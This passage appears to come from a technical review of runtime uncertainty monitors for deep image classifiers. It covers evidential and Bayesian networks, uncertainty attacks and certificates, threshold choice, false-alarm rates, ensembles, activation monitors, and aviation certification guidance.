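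In practice, extra loss terms keep the strength finite, so it depends on the designer's choices, such as the value of 100 in a prior network's target or the weight of the penalty on misplaced evidence. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman infer that learning at this level has to be Bayesian and needs a prior, which affects the network's uncertainty estimates. Jürgens and colleagues compared evidential methods with a reference distribution, in theory and in experiments, and also found that the methods' estimates of knowledge uncertainty have no faithful quantitative meaning.

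*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) notes that the objection does not cover distillation, in which the network learns to match a given distribution over class probabilities instead of training on labels alone. Malinin and Gales had similarly noted in 2019 that even the forward divergence is a sensible loss if samples from the correct distribution are available for each input. An ensemble can supply such samples, but training one requires much of the computation that a single Dirichlet network is meant to avoid.

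Sournac and colleagues acknowledge the objection and reply that evidential uncertainties are "often well-ranked in practice". A monitor with a threshold uses only the order of the scores, so a strength of 400 need not mean anything in itself, as long as inputs with higher strength are less likely to be misclassified. Jürgens and colleagues agree that common uses of these methods, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs, depend only on relative values.

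A simpler answer to the objection is that a monitor doesn't need the strength to detect misclassifications. EV-AT thresholds the entropy of the class probabilities, and the first part of its loss is a proper scoring rule for those probabilities. The objection still applies fully to monitors that threshold the strength or try to separate knowledge uncertainty from data uncertainty. In the 2018 experiments, the scores such monitors use never beat the largest class probability at finding errors.

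## Do the uncertainty estimates hold when an attacker alters the input?

An attacker who knows about a monitor can alter the input to change the network's uncertainty instead of its predicted class. Lowering the uncertainty makes the monitor accept predictions it should reject. Raising it makes the monitor reject good predictions until the fallback, such as a doctor who reviews rejected scans, is overloaded. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) calls these over-confidence and under-confidence attacks. Neither has to change the predicted class, so someone who checks only the system's accuracy would not notice them.

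Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much this can harm calibration. The table gives the calibration error in per cent, without an attack and under the most harmful of four attacks, none of which changed any predicted class. The attack budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

| Network | No attack | Under attack |
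|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 3.1 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 20.7 | 25.6 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 3.7 | 47.2 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 9.0 | 13.5 |

Adversarial training greatly reduced the damage from attacks, but the networks trained this way were worse calibrated to begin with. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network was better calibrated under attack than the adversarially trained one was without an attack.

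### The uncertainty span

Ledda and colleagues look for a measure that covers both kinds of attack at once. They use the entropy $H$ of the predicted class probabilities as the uncertainty, and define the uncertainty span of an input as the range of entropy an attacker can reach within the budget:

$$
\text{span}(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}H\big(p(x+\delta)\big)-\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}H\big(p(x+\delta)\big).
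$$

Suppose an image has an entropy of 0.5 nats, and an attacker with a limited perturbation budget can move that entropy anywhere between 0.2 and 1.1, a span of 0.9. A monitor that rejects inputs with entropy above 0.8 accepts the original image, but the attacker can alter the image so that the monitor rejects it. If the threshold is 1.2, the monitor accepts the image after any attack within the budget.

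Nobody can search all possible changes to an image, so the measured spans of uncertainty come from the attacks that researchers have tried. They are lower bounds because a better attack might widen them.

### Why adversarial training might narrow the span

The theoretical argument covers two classes and assumes so much data that only data uncertainty remains. Let $z$ be the true probability of the first class at some input and $\alpha$ the probability that the network gives it. Suppose an attacker can move the network's probability by $\beta$ in either direction. The expected loss under attack is then

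$$
-z\log(\alpha-\beta)-(1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta),
$$

which is lowest at

$$
\alpha=z-\beta\,(2z-1).
$$

Without an attacker, $\beta$ is zero and the best output is the true probability, $z$. With $z=0.9$ and $\beta=0.2$, the best output falls to 0.74 and its entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.57 nats, so adversarial training makes the network underconfident.

Ledda and colleagues infer that the span of entropy an attacker can reach shrinks at both ends. With two classes, entropy is highest at the decision boundary, so an attacker who cannot push an input to the boundary cannot reach the maximum. At the lower end, the network starts from a higher entropy, so the attacker must reduce it more to reach any given low value.

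The second step is informal because the theorem concerns the starting entropy and takes $\beta$ as given, but the numbers above support it. From a probability of 0.74, an attacker with $\beta=0.2$ can reach probabilities between 0.54 and 0.94, which span 0.46 nats of entropy. From 0.9, the same attacker can reach probabilities between 0.7 and 1, which span 0.61 nats, because entropy changes faster near certainty. Ledda and colleagues treat the theory as a guide for experiments, since real training may not reach the equilibrium it assumes.

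### Tests on 23 robust networks

They measured the span of 15 CIFAR-10 networks and 8 ImageNet networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, using 8,000 test images for each dataset. The budgets were 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 networks. Underconfidence is the average amount by which accuracy exceeds confidence on clean images.

| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy under attack | Mean span (nats) | Underconfidence |
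|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, special data augmentation | 52.5% | 0.335 | 0.39 |
| Wide ResNet, IKL loss | 67.7% | 0.347 | 0.32 |
| Wide ResNet, modified architecture | 71.1% | 0.368 | 0.27 |
| ResNet50, standard adversarial training | 49.3% | 0.821 | 0.09 |
| Wide ResNet, training that tracks the boundary | 63.9% | 0.920 | 0.15 |

All but one of the CIFAR-10 spans were between 0.34 and 0.92 nats, or 15% to 40% of the maximum possible entropy for ten classes. The ImageNet spans were between 1.35 and 2.27 nats, or 20% to 33% of the maximum for a thousand classes.

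The exception had a span of only 0.149, which Ledda and colleagues mark as unreliable. Its architecture is known to hamper gradient-based attacks, so another attack might have succeeded. Testing with ill-suited attacks is common enough that Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, built a benchmark for attacks. They warn that mismatched models, unverified code and unequal computing budgets can create a false sense of security.

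More robust networks tended to have narrower spans, but the relationship was loose. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between accuracy under attack and narrowness of span is about 0.44, calculated from the published table without the unreliable network. The network with the narrowest reliable span has one of the lowest accuracies under attack and is the most underconfident of the 15. The tables include no ordinary networks, so they can't show how much of the narrowness comes from adversarial training.

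Ledda and colleagues also tested images from outside the training classes. They mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 images from ten similar-looking CIFAR-100 classes, and attacked the CIFAR-100 images to lower their predictive entropy. For five of six wide residual networks, the AUROC for separating the two groups fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. For the sixth, which has the widest span in the table above, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, so the attacked images mostly had lower entropy than the CIFAR-10 images. An earlier study by the same group found that undefended networks were even more fragile, since a small perturbation could make their predictions less uncertain on unfamiliar images than on any familiar one.

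All these results concern the entropy of single deterministic networks. Ledda and colleagues did not test knowledge uncertainty, such as disagreement among an ensemble's members, because the leaderboard's robust networks don't provide it.

Calibration is a poor indicator of attacks on these networks. Because the networks are underconfident, an attack that raises their confidence can make them better calibrated. In experiments by Emde and colleagues, one such attack cut the calibration error of the adversarially trained ImageNet network from 9.0% to 0.9%. But when an attack raises the confidence of all predictions, more of the wrong ones pass a fixed confidence threshold.

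### A narrow span does not separate errors from correct predictions

Ledda and colleagues conclude that existing robust networks can protect uncertainty estimates without a special defence. In the benchmark by Sournac and colleagues, however, many errors by robust networks went undetected under attack. Both findings can be true, because the span limits how far an attacker can move each score, but a monitor also needs errors to have lower confidence than correct predictions. For example, a network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 for every image has a span of zero but an AUROC of only 0.5.

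The IKL loss, tested in both studies, illustrates the difference. In the table above, the IKL network's span is less than half that of the network with standard adversarial training. In Sournac and colleagues' benchmark, however, IKL-AT was worse than standard adversarial training at ranking its errors. The networks in the two studies differ in size and training data, so this comparison is only suggestive. It fits the underconfidence figures, since a network with low confidence on nearly every input has less room for its entropy to rise and less contrast between its correct and wrong predictions.

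An image's span limits how low its entropy can be after an attack changes the predicted class. The attacker must move the image past a point where the two most likely classes tie. Neither class can have more than half the probability there, so the entropy is at least $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. If the image's span is 0.37, its entropy after the attack is at least $0.69-0.37=0.32$. A monitor could catch all such errors by rejecting every image with entropy of 0.32 or more, but on four of the CIFAR-10 networks it would also reject nearly every clean image. These networks have mean spans between 0.35 and 0.38, and their clean entropies are spread fairly evenly from 0.6 to 1.8.

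A threshold of 1.2 might be more practical for these four networks. An attacker can then change the monitor's decision for any image whose reachable range includes 1.2. If every image had a span of 0.37, the attacker could do this for about $0.37/1.2$, or three in ten images. The monitor's decisions on the other seven would stay the same, whether or not they were correct.

### Dirichlet networks under attack

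A Dirichlet network's strength could fall on an altered image even if its class probabilities stay confident, which might help it detect the attack. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, tested four kinds of Dirichlet network: a prior network, an evidential network, a network that learns to imitate an ensemble, and PostNet, which estimates how densely the training data cover the region around an input. They scored uncertainty by differential entropy, which measures the spread of the Dirichlet distribution.

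The first test measured how well the uncertainty estimates separate correct from incorrect predictions. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the area under the precision–recall curve was between 93% and 99%. Under attacks on the predicted class with a Euclidean size of 0.5, it fell to between 8% and 38%. Only part of this drop reflects worse ranking. The area falls towards zero as attacks get stronger, which implies that correct predictions count as the positive class. The area then shrinks when few predictions remain correct, even if the ranking stays the same.

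In a second test, which gives clearer evidence, Kopetzki and colleagues checked whether high uncertainty could distinguish attacked images from clean ones. With equal numbers of both, random uncertainty estimates would score 50% and the worst possible estimates would score 30.7%. At the largest attack size on CIFAR-10, PostNet scored 31.2% and the network that imitates an ensemble scored 31.4%. Both networks were more certain about almost every attacked image than about almost every clean one, even though the attack targeted only the predicted class.

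Ordinary softmax scores have the same problem. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) found that the largest softmax probability did worse than chance at this task, because the attack raises confidence. The paper's own score, which checks whether the prediction survives small transformations of the image, reached an AUROC of 0.73 at a budget of 8/255, but this fell to 0.05 when the attacker also tried to keep the prediction stable. The attack then changed the class less often, so the attacker could rarely achieve both aims. The paper tested only one such attack, and others might avoid this trade-off.

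Kopetzki and colleagues also attacked the uncertainty estimates directly. PostNet's area under the precision–recall curve for distinguishing house-number photographs from CIFAR-10 images fell from 82% to 22% when they attacked the familiar images, and to 23% when they attacked the unfamiliar ones.

Adversarial training did not make the uncertainty estimates reliable on altered inputs. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues tested it without relying on attacks by using randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an input and can guarantee that the combined decision stays the same within a certain distance of that input. At a noise level of 0.1, an adversarially trained prior network had a guaranteed correct decision for 99.8% of familiar images and 0% of unfamiliar ones. At 0.2, it had one for 0% of familiar images and 100% of unfamiliar ones. The decisions were extremely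 stable only because the monitor classed almost every image as familiar at the lower noise level and as unfamiliar at the higher one. In the published version (2021), the researchers describe the effect of adversarial training as minor, and report that median smoothing, a defence that takes the median over noisy copies, made the networks significantly more robust.

### Do Bayesian networks do better?

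In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found implementation errors in the code behind several papers that reported that Bayesian networks resist or detect attacks. Once they fixed the errors, the evidence of robustness disappeared. Researchers had expected these networks to help because, if altered images are unlike the training data, the many parameter settings that fit the data should disagree about them.

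They also trained their own Bayesian networks with four methods, including Monte Carlo dropout and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a very slow method that comes closest to sampling from the true posterior. Simple attacks defeated all four. The attacks also caused a monitor meant to reject unfamiliar images to reject mostly familiar ones. Such a flood of false alarms is the goal of an under-confidence attack. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) reports a similar failure for networks trained with variational inference, where attacks on the uncertainty estimates sharply lowered the accuracy of accepted predictions at every threshold.

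Combining Bayesian networks with adversarial training could still help. *Adv-BNN* (2018) gave every weight a probability distribution and trained the network on adversarial examples. On three image datasets, it reported significantly higher accuracy under attack than adversarial training alone.

Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, repeated the test on one of the datasets, STL-10, which contains photographs in ten classes. Under the original attack with a budget of 0.035, the Bayesian network classified 37.6% of images correctly, compared with 30.6% for a well-tuned ordinary network with adversarial training. But the original attack did not properly account for the Bayesian network's random weights. Under an attack that did, its accuracy fell to 30.3%. At twice the budget, the stronger attack reduced its accuracy from 21.1% to 8.6%, below the ordinary network's 10.8%. Training the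 Bayesian network against the stronger attack raised its accuracy to 31.2% at the smaller budget and 13.4% at the larger one. Zimmermann considers this lead over the ordinary network small enough to come from the choice of settings.

Zimmermann measured only accuracy, so Bayesian adversarial training may still improve the uncertainty estimates without making the predicted class more robust. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) comes closer to testing this. It trains Bayesian networks on distributions of possible attacks and reports negative log-likelihood as well as accuracy. But negative log-likelihood depends on both calibration and ranking, so a separate test of how well the uncertainty estimates rank errors above correct predictions is still needed.

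### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that holds for every change within a given size, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Emde and colleagues build on a certificate for confidence that uses randomized smoothing. The system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input and averages the class probabilities. Let $z$ be the largest averaged probability. If an attacker changes the input by a Euclidean size of at most $R$, the new confidence $z'$ satisfies

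$$
\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(z)-\frac{R}{\sigma}\Big)\ \le\ z'\ \le\ \Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(z)+\frac{R}{\sigma}\Big),
$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard Gaussian.

If $\sigma=0.5$, $R=0.25$ and the confidence is 0.90, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.90)=1.28$ and $R/\sigma=0.5$, so the limits are $\Phi(0.78)=0.78$ and $\Phi(1.78)=0.96$. A monitor with a threshold of 0.75 will therefore accept this prediction under any alteration of size at most $R$. With a threshold of 0.80, an attacker might be able to get it rejected.

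The guarantee also applies to wrong predictions. If the prediction in this example is an error, the monitor with a threshold of 0.75 will always accept it. The bounds preserve the order of a right and a wrong prediction only if their ranges don't overlap. For a right prediction with a confidence of 0.90, the wrong one must have a confidence below 0.61.

The budget is also small. On a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, a Euclidean size of 0.25 amounts to changing every value by about 1/255. The usual change of 8/255 per value has a Euclidean size of 1.74. For this $R$, the formula gives a range from 0.01 to almost exactly 1, which guarantees practically nothing. Emde and colleagues also had to estimate the averaged probability, using 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with a 0.1% chance of error.

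They extend the guarantee from single predictions to whole test sets. The Brier score of the predicted class averages the squared difference between the confidence and 1 for a right prediction or 0 for a wrong one, and its worst case has an exact formula. If the certificate also guarantees that no predicted class changes, the attacker does the most damage by lowering the confidence of every right prediction to its lower bound and raising that of every wrong one to its upper bound. Suppose a network makes ten predictions, each with a confidence of 0.90, and gets nine right. Its Brier score is 0.09, and with the bounds above, no attack can raise it beyond 0.135. In that worst case, the nine right predictions would each have a confidence of 0.78 and the wrong one 0.96.

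The expected calibration error is harder to bound because a small change in confidence can move a prediction into a different bin. Emde and colleagues use an optimization program to search for the worst combination of these changes. The result is approximate, and the true worst case could be higher, so it isn't a strict guarantee.

Finally, they tried to improve these bounds by training on inputs altered to worsen calibration instead of accuracy. They started from networks that already had adversarial training and compared those with nearly the best guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new training lowered the worst calibration error they found from 10.9% to 10.0% at a radius of 0.05, and from 56.4% to 47.1% at a radius of 1.0. On ImageNet, the improvement was only one or two percentage points.

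## What does it take to run such a monitor in a deployed system?

A confidence score needs a threshold, a fallback and a log before it can protect a deployed system. Suppose a hospital's classifier labels a scan "benign" with a probability of 0.91, and the monitor accepts only predictions with a probability of 0.95 or more. The system then withholds the label and sends the scan to a doctor. It also records the scan, the score, the decision and, later, the doctor's diagnosis.

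The fallback has to be practical to use often. Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, suggest stopping a self-driving car at the side of the street or passing an image to a person. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) seeks a controller that keeps a system safe when its perception is wrong, and rules out trivial solutions such as always braking. The controller should also interfere with the original system as little as possible.

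In the hospital example, the log contains a diagnosis only for rejected scans, so it can be used to find false alarms but not missed errors. To estimate how many errors the monitor misses, doctors also have to check a random sample of the accepted scans.

### Even a good monitor can raise mostly false alarms

Suppose a network misclassifies 3% of 100,000 inputs, and its monitor catches 80% of the errors and rejects 5% of the correct predictions. This is a good monitor, with an AUROC of about 0.96 if the scores of right and wrong predictions follow bell curves of equal width.

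| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 2,400 | 600 | 3,000 |
| Right predictions | 4,850 | 92,150 | 97,000 |
| Total | 7,250 | 92,750 | 100,000 |

Only a third of the 7,250 alarms flag actual misclassifications. Among the accepted predictions, 0.65% are wrong, compared with 3% without a monitor. A random sample of 1,000 accepted predictions would contain only six or seven errors, so measuring how many errors the monitor misses requires checking many predictions.

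The share of alarms that are real depends on how often the network is wrong. With an error rate of 0.3%, the same monitor would raise 240 real alarms and 4,985 false ones, or about 21 false alarms for each real one. People who handle these alarms may start to ignore them, even though the monitor is just as good at ranking errors as before.

The fallback makes errors too. If doctors misjudge 10% of the 7,250 rejected scans, the whole system makes 725 + 600 = 1,325 errors, or 1.3%. The network is wrong on a third of the rejected scans, so a fallback with a higher error rate would increase the total number of errors.

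### Choosing the threshold

Weiss and Tonella choose the threshold by its false-alarm rate, the share of correct predictions that the monitor rejects. They run the network on validation data that resemble normal use, then pick the threshold that gives a tolerable rate, such as 1% or 10%. They don't use the network's errors to choose the threshold, because its errors on the validation data may not resemble those that occur in use.

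Another way to set the threshold is to weigh the burden of a review against the harm of an error. If accepting an error is 50 times as bad as having a doctor review a case, a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error exceeds 1 in 50, so the threshold should be 0.98. This rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, whereas the false-alarm rule needs only a ranking of predictions by confidence.

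Both rules rely on the data in deployment resembling the validation data. Dang and colleagues tested what happens when they differ. They combined four confidence scores, two types of network and three image datasets into 24 monitors. Each monitor classified predictions on a mix of normal images and one of nine threats, which included new classes, blur and adversarial attacks. They set the threshold using four kinds of tuning data: normal images alone, normal images with that threat, normal images with the other eight threats, and normal images with all nine.

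The thresholds were best when the threat was known in advance. Adding the other eight threats did not help, because they spread out the scores of both right and wrong predictions and shifted the threshold to a poor value. For an unknown threat, Dang and colleagues recommend tuning on normal images alone. They also warn that earlier evaluations may have been too favourable, because they either ignored the threshold or tuned it on data much like the test data.

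The tuning target also matters. A common choice is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of errors caught, but in 116 of 864 runs, tuning for F1 produced a threshold that rejected every input. For example, suppose 80 of 100 tuning examples are errors, and a monitor can catch 64 of them with two false alarms. Its F1 is 0.88, but rejecting all 100 examples gives 0.89.

Dang and colleagues therefore also used the g-mean, which multiplies the share of errors caught by the share of correct predictions accepted and takes the square root of the result. Rejecting everything gives a g-mean of zero. They recommended the g-mean as the target for normal images.

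But the g-mean doesn't account for how rare errors are. In the bell-curve example above, using it to set the threshold would make the monitor catch about 89% of errors and reject about 11% of correct predictions. The monitor would catch 270 more errors but raise about 5,800 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a false alarm, so the g-mean is a sensible default only when nobody can estimate this.

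### One network, dropout or an ensemble?

Weiss and Tonella compared these three options on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, European traffic signs and ImageNet. For ImageNet, they averaged the results of eight pretrained networks. They set each threshold for a false-alarm rate of about 10% on normal validation images, then tested the monitors on both normal and corrupted images.

The table shows the accuracy of accepted predictions, with coverage in brackets. For dropout and the ensemble, the confidence score is the average probability of the predicted class.

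| Test images | No monitor | Softmax score, one network | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, normal | 74% | 84% (79%) | 85% (78%) | Not tested |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 50% | 75% (54%) | 76% (52%) | Not tested |
| Digits, corrupted | 74% | 96% (48%) | 96% (47%) | 96% (46%) |

All three monitors improved accuracy, and they performed almost equally well in these tests. But the false-alarm rate did not stay at 10%. On corrupted digits, the softmax monitor accepted correct predictions for 0.48 × 0.96 = 46% of all images. The network classified 74% correctly, so the monitor rejected about 38% of the correct predictions. On corrupted ImageNet images, the same calculation gives 19%.

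The error rate among accepted ImageNet predictions also rose, from 16% on normal images to 25% on corrupted ones. A threshold chosen on normal data therefore does not guarantee the number of false alarms or the accuracy of accepted predictions once the data change.

Weiss and Tonella also ranked eleven combinations of network and score by the harmonic mean of coverage and the accuracy of accepted predictions. On the three datasets for which they trained ensembles, an ensemble scored by the share of its networks that disagree with the overall choice had the best average rank, 3.94. The softmax score of a single network came second at 5.14, ahead of every dropout score (5.78 or worse) and the ensemble's average probability (6.17). The order varied by dataset, with ensembles taking the top four places on CIFAR-10 and the softmax score ranking first on traffic signs.

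The winning score may rank first partly because its threshold is looser. The score counts votes, so it can take only a few values, and its threshold often can't match the intended false-alarm rate. On normal digits, it accepted 95% of images, compared with about 88% for the other scores. On corrupted digits, it accepted 65%, but 9% of the accepted predictions were wrong, compared with 4% for the single network. The ranking gives coverage as much weight as accuracy, which may be the wrong balance where errors are dangerous.

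Weiss and Tonella conclude that no method is best in every case and that developers should compare monitors on the actual system. They recommend ensembles when resources allow and a single network otherwise.

### What five networks cost

Processing an input takes a forward pass through the network, and training on it also takes a backward pass to compute gradients. With FGSM, the first pair of passes provides the gradients for both the weights and the pixels, and the altered input requires a second pair, so training takes twice as much computation. A ten-step PGD attack takes ten pairs to build the altered input and one more to train on it.

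The table counts computation relative to one ordinary network, assuming that all networks train for the same number of steps.

| Setup | Training | Each prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 1 |
| One network, FGSM | 2 | 1 |
| One network, ten-step PGD | 11 | 1 |
| Five networks | 5 | 5 |
| Five networks, FGSM | 10 | 5 |
| Five networks, ten-step PGD | 55 | 5 |
| One network, 50 dropout passes | 1 | 50 |

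Five processors can run five networks in about the time it takes to run one, but the total computation stays the same and the system has to store five sets of weights. Dropout takes less computation than the table suggests if only the last layers use it, because the earlier layers then need to run only once. Five networks may be too few. Weiss and Tonella needed about 20 dropout passes, or about 20 ensemble members, to get close to the accuracy they reached with many more.

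Distillation can reduce the cost of each prediction to that of one network. A new network, the student, learns to reproduce the ensemble's averaged probabilities $\bar p_k$ instead of the original labels. If $q_k$ are the student's probabilities, the loss is

$$
L=-\sum_k \bar p_k\log q_k ,
$$

which is lowest when $q=\bar p$, by Gibbs' inequality. Training becomes more expensive, since someone still has to train the five networks first, and the student adds at least a sixth.

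The student has to be trained on images beyond those the ensemble has already fitted. On fitted images, the averaged probabilities are close to the original labels, so they contain little information about uncertainty. Unlabelled or altered images can help, because the ensemble provides the targets.

A student that learns only the networks' average prediction is enough for a monitor that thresholds the averaged probability, but it can't reproduce how much the networks disagree. A monitor that needs the disagreement can use a Dirichlet student, which also learns the spread of the networks' predictions.

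Few users have the resources to pretrain a large image model five times. Training five final layers on one frozen network takes much less compute, but in the 2026 tests by Jebeli and colleagues, disagreement among the layers never beat the softmax score. Shin and Kim's distance score rarely beat it on ImageNet networks. For large pretrained models, the softmax score is a sensible starting point, and any replacement should outperform it on the user's own data.

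### Monitors that watch internal activations

Some monitors ignore the output probabilities and check whether the network's internal activity resembles its activity during training. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, build one as follows:

1. Run the training images through the finished network. For each correctly classified image, record which units in a late layer are on (above zero) and which are off.
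2. Store these patterns separately for each class, and add every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most $\gamma$ units.
3. In use, look for the new input's pattern among those of the predicted class, and raise an alarm if it is missing.

With three units, a stored pattern of 001 and $\gamma=1$, the monitor also accepts 101, 011 and 000. A larger $\gamma$ means fewer alarms. The table shows the results on handwritten digits, where the network misclassified 1.19% of images. The last column can be calculated from the other figures.

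| $\gamma$ | Inputs with an alarm | Alarms that are real errors | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

At $\gamma=2$ the monitor is quiet and nearly a third of its alarms are real, but it misses five out of six errors.

On German traffic signs, Cheng and colleagues built a monitor only for the stop sign, using a quarter of the 84 units in one layer. At $\gamma=3$, the monitor raised alarms on 4.58% of inputs, and the network had misclassified 54.54% of those. These percentages match 11 alarms and 6 errors among 240 images, and the results for smaller $\gamma$ also fit 240 images. With so few alarms, one error more or fewer would change the 54.54% to 64% or 45%. The experiment doesn't compare the monitor with a softmax score.

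Cheng and colleagues argue that such a monitor is easier to certify than a statistical one, because an alarm always means that the pattern is absent from the stored set. However, the network may still label an unfamiliar input correctly. Weiss and Tonella point out that activation monitors also can't help with data uncertainty. For example, a digit halfway between a 1 and a 4 may produce a familiar pattern.

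*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) also uses the network's known errors. The method groups similar examples and records the range of each unit's values in each group, separately for correct and wrong predictions. The monitor accepts an input that falls only within the ranges for correct predictions, marks it as uncertain if it falls within both kinds, and otherwise rejects it. Many uncertain inputs can mean that the ranges are too wide or that the monitored layer doesn't separate errors from correct predictions.

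Internal activity is especially useful for monitoring object detectors, which must find objects as well as name them. A detector that overlooks a pedestrian may output nothing at that spot, which leaves no confidence score to threshold (*TRIM*, 2026). For detectors that use laser scans, early layers reveal such failures better than the last ones because the early layers' finer spatial resolution suits the sparse scans. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) trains a predictor directly on whether a detector has missed a person.

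Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) survey monitors that check a network's inputs, internal activity or outputs in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*. They conclude that no single monitor covers all the risks. Input monitors have trouble detecting subtle problems, internal monitors often need a lot of computation, and output monitors miss errors made with high confidence. Of the 16 methods in their overview, only three target ordinary mistakes or missed objects, while most detect unfamiliar or adversarial inputs.

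The survey covers only monitors that leave the network unchanged, because they require no retraining and preserve any certification the network already has. Adversarial training alters the network, and the changed network needs a new assessment.

### A separate network as judge

A developer can also leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network to detect its errors. The second network needs examples of errors to learn from, and a good classifier makes few. *Soft-Label Supervised Meta-Model with Adversarial Samples for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses adversarial examples to supply more. For each correctly classified image in a set of about 10,000, the method searches for a slightly altered version that the classifier gets wrong and adds it to the second network's training data as an error.

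The study tried two kinds of label for the judge: hard labels, which only mark a prediction as right or wrong, and soft labels, which also reflect the classifier's confidence. If the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.4, the soft label is 0.4 when the prediction is right and −0.6 when it is wrong.

The table shows how adding adversarial examples changed the results, in percentage points. Average precision summarises the precision–recall curve for errors.

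| Judge | Errors caught, SVHN | Errors caught, CIFAR-10 | Average precision, SVHN | Average precision, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels, final layer | +41 | +29 | −7 | −3 |
| Hard labels, several layers | +72 | +49 | −2 | −4 |
| Soft labels, final layer | +4 | About 0 | −2 | −3 |
| Soft labels, several layers | +3 | +1 | −4 | −2 |

The large gains with hard labels probably come from those judges' fixed threshold of 0.5. Based on the classifiers' test accuracy, there were about 10 correct predictions for every error on CIFAR-10 and about 21 on SVHN, and a judge trained on such imbalanced data learns to label almost every prediction correct. Adding one artificial error per correct prediction balances the data and pushes more scores below 0.5. The soft-label judges, whose threshold was tuned on validation data, gained almost nothing. Average precision, which doesn't depend on the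 threshold, fell in all eight comparisons. Tuning the threshold might therefore have worked as well as adding adversarial examples.

### Trials with vehicles and aircraft

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tested a perception monitor in 100 challenging scenarios. The network failed without any internal warning in 31 of them. The monitor caught 29 of these failures and raised no false alarms in normal operation. It checks the network's output against written rules over time. For example, it raised an alarm when the network stopped detecting a nearby pedestrian who had not left the area. It missed an object that stayed in view with the wrong label, because it had no rule against that kind of mislabelling. These results are strong evidence for checking consistency over time, but not for using the uncertainty of single predictions to detect errors. A hospital classifier that receives only one scan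 per patient couldn't use such a check, because it has no sequence of outputs to compare.

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* describes a flight test of a monitor that checks whether a system is operating within the conditions it was designed for. In a related demonstration, an aircraft aborted its landing because of puppets representing people on the ground. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies several kinds of monitor to a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. It argues that separate research communities have each covered only some of the risks.

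Medical evidence is further from everyday use. Jebeli and colleagues, for example, tested their scores on stored retinal photographs, so they couldn't measure how doctors respond to thousands of false alarms.

### What certification guidance asks

Much of the detailed guidance for aviation comes from EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people and systems that act under human oversight. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) lists the main parts of EASA's earlier guidance as trustworthiness analysis, assurance of the data and the learning process, explainability, and reduction of the remaining safety risk. A runtime monitor would fit best in the last of these.

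Deploying a monitor also requires evidence that its uncertainty estimates are sound. *CoDANN II*, a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, discusses how to validate uncertainty estimates and how to monitor a network that detects other aircraft. Valentin proposes testing calibration within subgroups as well as on average. For example, a landing system could be overconfident at night and underconfident by day but still look calibrated overall.

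Formal rules are still being developed. EASA published a proposal on AI trustworthiness on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes it as detailed specifications responding to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and plans for a second proposal in 2026.

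A document published by EASA notes that the concept papers leave several questions open about practical ways to demonstrate compliance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework sets high-level objectives but gives limited guidance on turning a system's operating conditions into requirements for its network. Those conditions also determine which validation data are suitable for setting a monitor's threshold.
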